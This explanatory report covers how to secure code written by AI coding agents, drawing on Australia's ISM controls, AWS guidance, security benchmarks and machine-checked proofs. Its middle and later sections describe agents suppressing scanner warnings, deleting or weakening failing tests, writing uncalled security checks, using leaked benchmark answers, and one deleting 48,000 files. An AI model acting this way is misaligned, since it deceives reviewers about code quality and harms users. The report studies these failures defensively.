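The ISM's software development chapter covers much of the same ground as NIST's framework. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* explains that the ISM's June 2026 edition explicitly brought AI developers into scope. The refund fix therefore needs the same security work whether the developer or the agent writes it.

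Application control is one of the Essential Eight, but the Australian Signals Directorate marks every control in this chapter as not applicable to the Essential Eight. An Australian organisation could therefore reach the highest Essential Eight maturity level, with strict allowlisting on every machine, and still have no threat model or security tests for the software it writes.

ISM-2033 recommends documenting security requirements and maintaining them throughout the lifecycle, and ISM-2034 recommends the same for security design decisions. ISM-1238 recommends threat modelling, and ISM-2039 recommends continuing to review the threat model so that it matches the software as built.

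That last control becomes harder to follow when an agent makes many changes a day. An annual review would soon be out of date, and reviewing every change would take too much time. A company could instead require a review whenever a change adds an external input, a dependency or access to another credential. In the payments example, adding the decimal library would require a review, but editing the rounding code wouldn't.

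ISM-0402 recommends three types of security testing before every release and periodically afterwards. Static analysis (SAST) examines code without running it. Dynamic analysis (DAST) probes the running software from outside. Software composition analysis (SCA) identifies the components in use and checks them for known vulnerabilities.

The directorate also recommends peer review of all critical and security-related components, and unit and integration tests that cover misuse as well as normal use. It suggests independent testing to avoid the bias of developers who test their own software. The same concern applies at least as strongly to an agent that writes the tests for its own code.

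The chapter does not specify whether a second agent counts as a peer. Read literally, it could allow one agent to review another's work if AI is a software developer. The directorate's advice on testing suggests otherwise. ISM-2122 recommends using suitable AI models to augment security testing, but the accompanying text says the models should supplement traditional methods and skilled people should validate all of the models' findings.

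ISM-2155, new in September 2026, recommends reproducible builds, which let others verify that a release came from the stated source code. Two parties build the same source separately, with the same tools and settings, and compare cryptographic hashes of the results. If the hashes match, it is unlikely that someone altered the release on just one of the build machines.

This would expose an attacker who had taken over the payments company's build server, provided the second build ran somewhere else. It might not expose the impostor library, because if the library tampers with the release the same way each time, both builds will contain the same change and their hashes will match.

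When a vulnerability is found, ISM-1909 recommends analysing its root cause and, as far as possible, removing the whole class of vulnerability. Other controls call for a public way to report vulnerabilities and for timely repair and disclosure. This work continues long after the agent's session ends, so the company needs records that connect a vulnerability to the change that introduced it. An issue tracker, which ISM-2025 recommends, helps by linking development tasks to the reasons for them.

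### Security skills and ISM-2121

Under ISM-2121, also from June 2026, organisations shouldn't use software developers who lack the security knowledge and skills their project or task requires. iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills* describes it as a vetting requirement for coders. Because the chapter counts AI as a developer, the control applies to coding agents too. Two related controls recommend a register of what each developer knows and training for those who lack the required skills.

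IDM interprets ISM-2121 as requiring an organisation to judge whether an AI agent is capable enough for the risk and complexity of the work, and to keep evaluating the code it produces. A list of approved tools would not be enough. IDM points out that the ISM doesn't explain how to assess an agent's competence, whether human review can make up for a weak model, or what evidence would be sufficient.

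A written exam would be poor evidence, though the easiest to collect. Most current models can explain how to prevent a double refund, but they are less certain to prevent one when the request is about rounding.

A sample of real work would be more informative. The payments company could take 30 past changes that needed a security precaution nobody had mentioned in the request, have the agent redo them in a sandbox, and test the results. If all 30 passed, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, by the same rule of three that applies to an agent's track record. The company would also need to use changes the model hadn't seen in training, which is difficult for open-source projects.

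The test result would apply to a particular combination of model, harness and instructions, so a useful register entry would record the versions tested, the types of task and the date. An agent's security skills can change overnight when the supplier replaces the model, which rarely happens with a person's, so the company would need to repeat at least part of the test after each replacement.

Security training for developers has no exact equivalent for AI coding agents. The closest substitutes are better reference material, a more capable model, or written security instructions, which the agent has to load again every session.

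ISM-2121 makes no exception for supervised developers, so on a strict reading human review can't compensate for missing skills. However, the control refers to the skills a task requires, so a company could define the agent's task as drafting code for a skilled developer who remains responsible for it. Many organisations will probably comply this way, but the control then depends on careful review, and reviewers miss a lot in large changes. For code that moves money or checks passwords, it would be safer to require both a good result on the work sample and review by someone with the relevant skills.

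### Joining the two in AWS's framework

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* combines lifecycle practices with limits on the agent. It divides controls into those that shape the agent's work while it writes code and those that check the result in the build pipeline. AWS presents both kinds as additions to an organisation's existing lifecycle controls, which it says still apply.

The first layer is a steering document, where the security team writes requirements, such as "no hardcoded credentials", that every agent session loads. This puts part of PO.1 in the agent's prompt. AWS says steering makes secure code more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so it pairs the document with automatic checks that can block a merge.

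AWS also recommends a reviewed specification before the agent writes any code. Each requirement uses a fixed form: WHEN a condition holds, THE SYSTEM SHALL behave in a stated way. For a bug fix, the specification also lists behaviour that must not change. The payments team might write:

```
WHEN a refund would bring total refunds above the original payment,
THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse it.

Unchanged: refunds in currencies without decimal places.
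```

The first requirement gives the agent and the reviewer a reason to consider duplicate refunds, and a tester can turn it directly into a test. But someone has to think of the requirement first. Specifications record the results of threat modelling, which AWS's framework doesn't include as a separate control.

AWS recommends giving each MCP server only the tools the agent needs and a dedicated credential rather than the developer's. Hooks can run a scanner whenever the agent saves a file. When the agent finishes a task, another hook can have a model check whether it changed files outside the specification.

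After the agent commits its code, the pipeline runs four scans. It looks first for exposed secrets, because that check takes the fewest resources, then runs static analysis, checks dependencies, and compares infrastructure settings with written policies. A critical finding stops the build. AWS is inconsistent about high-severity findings. It says to block them in one passage and to require a justification for them in another.

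A second model then screens the pull request before a person sees it. AWS recommends using a different model from the one that wrote the code where practical, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. Branch rules require human approval for most changes, and a second person reviews sensitive ones.

For the payments bug, this arrangement is much better than either half alone. The specification covers double refunds, the scoped credential limits what an attacker can do with hostile text, and the merge rule sends the workflow change to a reviewer. The arrangement does little about root causes, although AWS suggests using issues that scanners and reviewers find to improve the steering rules. AWS sells tools that implement much of the framework and gives no measurements of how well it works.

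### A lifecycle without operational controls

It would be a mistake for a company to treat the table as a ranking and spend its whole budget on threat models and scanners. The agent controls meet few of the practices, but most lifecycle checks examine finished software, and a coding agent can do serious damage before the software is finished.

In the running example, an impostor library could steal the developer's keys at step two, when the agent installs it. A scan of the pull request at step six may keep the library out of the product, but the attacker would already have the keys. Likewise, a threat model of the payments service would not have protected the 48,000 files that an agent deleted while rebuilding a test environment.

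Attackers also target developers' machines. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), draft guidance on applying the framework, lists compromised developer machines, weak development infrastructure and inadequate access controls among the weaknesses attackers often exploit. Its demonstrations will combine least-privilege access with security checks throughout the lifecycle.

In principle, a company that followed NIST's full framework would already have these controls, because PO.5 covers them. But PO.5 accounts for only two of the 49 tasks, and organisations choose which tasks to prioritise, so they could leave these two out. A company that only uses a coding agent might also miss the ISM's four controls on tool permissions, external content and logging for agents, because they are in a section about developing AI applications.

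The lifecycle's checks also depend on operational controls. An agent that can edit the scanner's settings can exclude the refund code from the scan, perhaps only to get past a failing scan and finish the task.

### What a required scan proves

Many teams combine the two approaches by requiring a scan before a change can merge. The repository's server waits for the result and blocks the merge if the scanner reports a serious problem. This takes little effort and reliably ensures that nobody forgets the scan.

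A passing scan proves only that a particular version of the scanner, with particular settings, examined a particular version of the code and reported nothing above the team's threshold. Even this holds only if the agent can't forge the result or change the settings.

Passing static analysis doesn't prove that code is secure. Static analysis works well for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as building a database query from unchecked input. But a general-purpose scanner has no rule that a payment should be refunded only once, so it may well pass code that refunds it twice. AWS notes more generally that code can pass every fixed check and still be functionally wrong.

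Dependency scans have a similar gap. They compare components with lists of known vulnerabilities, so they may miss a malicious package that an attacker published yesterday. A clean result for the decimal library is therefore weaker evidence that it is safe if the library is new.

How much a pass should reassure the team depends on how often the scanner catches the flaw in question. Suppose a share `p` of changes contain a certain type of flaw and the scanner catches a share `d` of those. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a change still contains the flaw after passing is:

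`P(flaw | pass) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)`

In a hypothetical example where 20% of changes had a particular flaw and the scanner caught 90% of those flaws, a change that passed would have about a 2% chance of containing the flaw. If the scanner couldn't detect that type of flaw, the chance would remain 20%. A pass can therefore be good evidence that database queries are safe without being evidence that refunds are handled correctly.

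An agent asked to make a required scan pass may repair the flaw, but it may instead add a comment that tells the scanner to ignore the line. It could likewise suppress warnings to meet ISM-2032, which recommends that automated tests finish without warnings before a build. Booth and colleagues allow exceptions for warnings that turn out to be false or irrelevant, but a person should decide on those exceptions, not the agent whose code caused the warning.

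The payments company could keep the scanner's settings in a file that only the security team can approve changes to, and list every new exception at the top of the pull request. It could also occasionally scan a sample file with a known flaw to confirm that the scanner still works, since a scan that examines no files can also pass the merge gate.

A passing result also goes out of date. Researchers may discover a serious flaw in the decimal library a month after the merge, while the gate's record still shows a pass. ISM-2102 therefore recommends retesting stored code and components throughout the lifecycle, including those that have not changed.

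## How secure the code is that agents write

Suppose the payments company's developer asks the agent for one more feature, a page where customers can see their past refunds. The agent stays within all its limits and writes an endpoint, which is a web address that the company's app can call to fetch data:

```python
@app.get("/accounts/<account_id>/refunds")
@login_required
def list_refunds(account_id):
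    return jsonify(refunds_for(account_id))
```

The `@login_required` line blocks anyone who hasn't logged in, but no line checks that the account number in the URL belongs to the logged-in customer. Any customer can therefore read another customer's refunds by changing that number. The feature appears to work because customers who look up their own refunds get the right answer.

### Why the agent's limits don't catch the flaw

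The agent wrote ordinary Python in a folder it was supposed to edit. The allowlist approves the Python interpreter but doesn't check the code it runs, and the command rules permit the edit and the tests. The sandbox doesn't block the work, because writing the endpoint requires no outside server or secret. Source trust levels don't flag the change, since the agent may have read only the developer's request and reviewed internal code. The pull request doesn't change the build workflow, so it needs no approval from a configuration owner.

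The flaw causes harm in production, where the agent's permissions no longer matter. The payments service needs access to every customer's refunds, and the new endpoint lets any customer use that access. This makes the service itself a confused deputy, and a narrower credential for the agent wouldn't have prevented the flaw.

Several steps in a secure development lifecycle could catch the flaw. A written requirement that customers see only their own accounts would give the agent and the reviewer something to check the code against. A threat model would probably list a curious customer among the likely attackers. Most directly, a test could log in as one customer and ask for another's refunds:

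```python
def test_refunds_are_private(client):
    client.login("alice")
    response = client.get("/accounts/bob/refunds")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

The endpoint fails this test because it returns Bob's refunds instead of a "not found" error. A general-purpose scanner can look for endpoints without a login check, but it has no rule for who owns which account, just as it had none for the double refund.

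### How often agents write working, secure code

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave flaws of this kind. They collected 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had agents rewrite it from a description of only what the software should do. Each vulnerability has three tasks, in which the agent rewrites a function, whole files or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks in seven languages. One set of hidden tests checks that the code works, and another attacks the running program to see whether the vulnerability remains. The agents got one attempt at each task, with no network access.

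The six models wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the code was also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, but it secured all three sizes of the same problem for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities, so one success was weak evidence that it would avoid the same flaw next time.

The rates differ a lot by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Working and secure, all six models |
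|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths and uploads | 24.3% |
| Injection, where input runs as a command or query | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Missing input checks | 14.6% |
| Requests to servers the program shouldn't contact | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to what the agent has to know. A careful programmer adds a bounds check without being asked, and everything needed to write it is in the surrounding code. Access control depends on a policy about who may do what, which the task descriptions never state. The missing ownership check in the payments service is an access control flaw.

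Newer models do better, judging by a second benchmark that people have run repeatedly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, which has 186 feature requests from open-source projects where human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of them and secure code for 11.8%. The security company Endor Labs extended SusVibes into a league table that it calls the Agent Security League:

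| Result from | Agent tool and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% |
| March 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% |
| June 2026 | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

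The rate of secure code rose about sixfold in seven months, though part of the increase may come from a change Endor Labs made to its grading in June. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, attributes the ten-point gap between the two June results to the agent tool, or harness, since the model and the tasks were the same.

Other benchmarks support the same conclusion. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites one with 105 tasks in C and C++, on which the best tested combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. *BAXBENCH* (2025) has models build web back ends in 392 tasks, but its original scores are out of date because they come from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

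Every task in the first benchmark comes from a place where somebody once left a serious flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and complicated repairs. The results therefore don't mean that three-quarters of all the code agents write is insecure. They also can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because the original programmers, whose mistakes gave rise to the tasks, would have scored zero.

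Field data gives much lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. That is probably an underestimate, because flaws such as a missing ownership check are hard to detect. For the payments company, the benchmarks better show what happens when a task carries an unmentioned security risk, while the field data is closer to an average file.

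### Security instructions

The cheapest improvement is to ask. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one extra sentence telling them to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 |
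| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 |

The share of working code changed by about three points at most, so the extra security had little effect on whether the code worked. The security gain is large for one sentence, and it implies that three of the models could avoid many flaws they would otherwise have left in. This result is newer than that of the original SusVibes study, in which Zhao and colleagues found that adding hints about vulnerabilities to the request didn't solve the problem.

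More than half of the tasks still failed with the reminder, and the two types of flaw at the bottom of the earlier table barely improved. The agents in Endor Labs' league also receive an instruction to follow security best practices, so even the 37.4% in September includes any benefit from that instruction.

General advice can probably help only so much because it doesn't include facts about the business. OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, suggests instructing coding assistants to enforce access control, among other things. An agent could try to follow that instruction and still check only that the user is logged in. The sentence "customers may see refunds only on accounts they own" leaves much less room for error and takes no longer to write.

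### Scanners, reviewing agents and independent tests

A scanner can return its findings to the agent, which then repairs the code and runs the scan again. *Securing AI-Generated Code* proposes a pipeline of this kind. How much it helps depends on two rates:

`share of flaws removed = d × r`

Here `d` is the share of flaws the scanner detects, and `r` is the share of detected flaws that the agent repairs properly. For a missing ownership check, `d` may be close to zero, and then the agent's skill at repairs makes little difference.

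The repair rate isn't high either, at least on hard problems. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks that required identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, and no combination of model and agent tool fully succeeded on more than 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed about 25%. Average scores were far better, between 51 and 76, because agents often repaired part of the problem. A partial repair can be worse than none if it convinces a reviewer that the issue is fixed. The repair rate should be higher when a scanner points to the exact line, since agents in *SecProbe* also had to find the flaw.

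Agents that review code could catch flaws that scanner rules can't describe. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 44.0% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. All six succeeded on only 19 of the 450 tasks. The models evidently fail on different tasks, which supports AWS's advice to review code with a different model from the one that wrote it.

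The 44.0% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a company would reach it only by running all six models on every task and recognising the secure answer whenever one appeared. For the other 56% of tasks, no model wrote a secure version. The figure also doesn't directly measure how well models review code, since a model may spot a flaw in someone else's code that it would have left in its own, or miss one that it would have avoided.

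Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) is more directly relevant to the ownership check. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work, and it rarely triggers the crashes or warnings that automated tools look for. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A company may therefore be able to start without an elaborate system of agents, by having a model list who should be able to use each endpoint and then compare that list with the code.

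Human reviewers could in principle catch what the models miss, but their time is expensive. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates the cost using the September results for Claude Fable 5.1. Of 156 changes that passed all the functional tests, 67 were secure and 89 (57%) still had the flaw. Running the agent cost $672, or about $10 for each secure change. Identifying the secure changes would require reviewing all 156, which would cost about $7,800 at half an hour per change and $100 an hour.

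Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells security tools, and the half-hour is an assumption. It may be too short for a difficult change, and reviewers also miss a lot in large ones. Still, generating code more cheaply doesn't reduce the work of reading it, so companies have a reason to spend human time on requirements and attack tests, which they can reuse on every later change.

Tests that the coding agent didn't write are only a partial answer. The 89 insecure changes in Haynes's example passed the projects' own functional tests, which the agent hadn't written. Haynes describes a compiler flaw in which the code records the length of some data before copying it, while the secure version copies the data first. Both versions pass every functional test, but the flawed one lets an attacker write outside the permitted memory, and only a test that attempted the attack would detect this.

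Wu and colleagues kept their attack tests hidden from the agents, so their results don't show how much agents would improve if they could run such tests while working. The improvement could be large, but an agent could also write code that handles only the attack in the test. To catch this, a company could give the agent some attack tests and keep others for the build server.

### When passing tests mislead

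An agent that has to make the tests pass can change the code or change the tests. Suppose the payments company's test for private refunds fails. The right solution is to add the ownership check, but the agent could also delete the test or weaken it to accept either a refusal or a successful response. The build server would report success in all three cases.

A less obvious problem arises when the agent bases its tests on what the code already does. It might log in as Alice, request Bob's refunds, see that the endpoint returns them and write a test that expects this. If someone later adds the missing ownership check, the test fails, and another agent may remove the check to make the test pass.

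It is unclear how often agents delete or weaken tests in everyday work, but Wu and colleagues document related behaviour. Their security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model, and found that when Kimi K3's own tests exposed a security problem, the model tended to argue that the test was too strict instead of fixing the code. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks that the program never called, which would mislead a reviewer who searched for the check by name.

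An agent can also test its code carefully and still miss a security flaw. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data files. It wrote a test program, found and fixed a bug with corrupt files, and expanded the tests from 27 checks to 33. The added checks tested ordinary use more thoroughly but did not include an attack. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it used a file parser that lets an uploaded file choose which kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe version and passed all the tests.

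Even tests written by people can reward the wrong thing. Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues inherited from an earlier dataset searched the source code for certain words instead of running an attack. In one case, adding a single comment was enough to pass. The researchers rewrote the tests and then checked them in three ways:

- The security tests had to fail on the vulnerable code.
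- Both the security and functional tests had to pass on the repaired code.
- The security tests had to fail on vulnerable code that contained the whole repair as comments.

The payments company could do much the same on a small scale. After adding the ownership check, a developer would temporarily remove it and confirm that the privacy test fails. To detect deleted or weakened tests, the build server could run the main branch's tests on the agent's new code, as well as the agent's version of the tests. Some old tests will fail because the intended behaviour has changed, and a person can approve each change to them. This wouldn't catch a new test that expects the wrong behaviour, so someone still has to read the new tests.

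High benchmark scores can also be misleading. Compagna (2026) found that some agents in Endor Labs' league passed security tests by finding leaked answers in their workspace or recalling the project's published fix. Such an agent may do much worse on the payments company's private code, which it has never seen. Memory can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

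### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program does what it must. The proof can cover every input, while a test covers only the inputs someone chose. Someone first writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program satisfies it. A small, well-examined program checks the proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the proof can come from an unreliable author, including a language model. Formal verification gives the strongest assurance available about code. Until recently it took experts years of work, so few projects attempted it.

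Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzz-testing service for open-source software. Each fuzz test already checks that the program doesn't crash. The researchers turned this requirement into a specification for the compiled program, Claude wrote the proof, and the Rocq proof checker verified it. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found.

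The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed input into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). This is a much stronger result than a long record of passed tests, because ordinary fuzz testing can run for years without trying the one input that causes a failure.

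The proofs have clear limits:

| Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | That the library's answers are correct |
| The 239 tested entry points | Other parts of the libraries |
| All inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Errors from operations that overlap |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | Versions for other processors |
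| Behaviour under a model of Linux with fixed memory | Behaviour where the real system differs from the model |

Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies only to the patched version, so a company still using the old version gets no guarantee from it.

The processor restriction matters because most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. In early work on x86, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program. Proving properties of the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler, which could introduce an error into correct source code.

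Another proved program, lean-zip, had two bugs outside what its proofs covered. Ten agents built and proved lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, according to kirancodes.me. Later testing, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), found both bugs but no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. One bug let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that the proofs had assumed was correct.

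Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this view, but lean-zip's missing specification supports it. They also point out that writing a formal specification is useful even without a finished proof, because it forces people and models to state their assumptions. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts.

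For the payments company, the decimal library would be a good candidate for proof. The rules of decimal arithmetic are precise and rarely change, so a specification could cover correct rounding as well as the absence of crashes. The double-refund bug would be harder to rule out by proof because it depends on overlapping requests, which the Anthropic project's model of a program doesn't include.

A no-crash proof wouldn't expose the refund endpoint's flaw at all. When the endpoint sends Alice a list of Bob's refunds, it runs exactly as written and exits normally. The specification would have to include ownership:

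`for every customer c and account a: if c receives refunds from a, then c owns a`

A proof of this statement for the whole service would be stronger than the privacy test, because it would cover every endpoint and every pair of customers. But it would require a model of the login system and the database, which is a lot of work for a company that could add the test in five minutes. The statement may also be wrong, since two people can share an account and support staff may need to see a customer's refunds to answer a complaint. Someone at the company has to decide who counts as entitled before an agent can prove anything useful.
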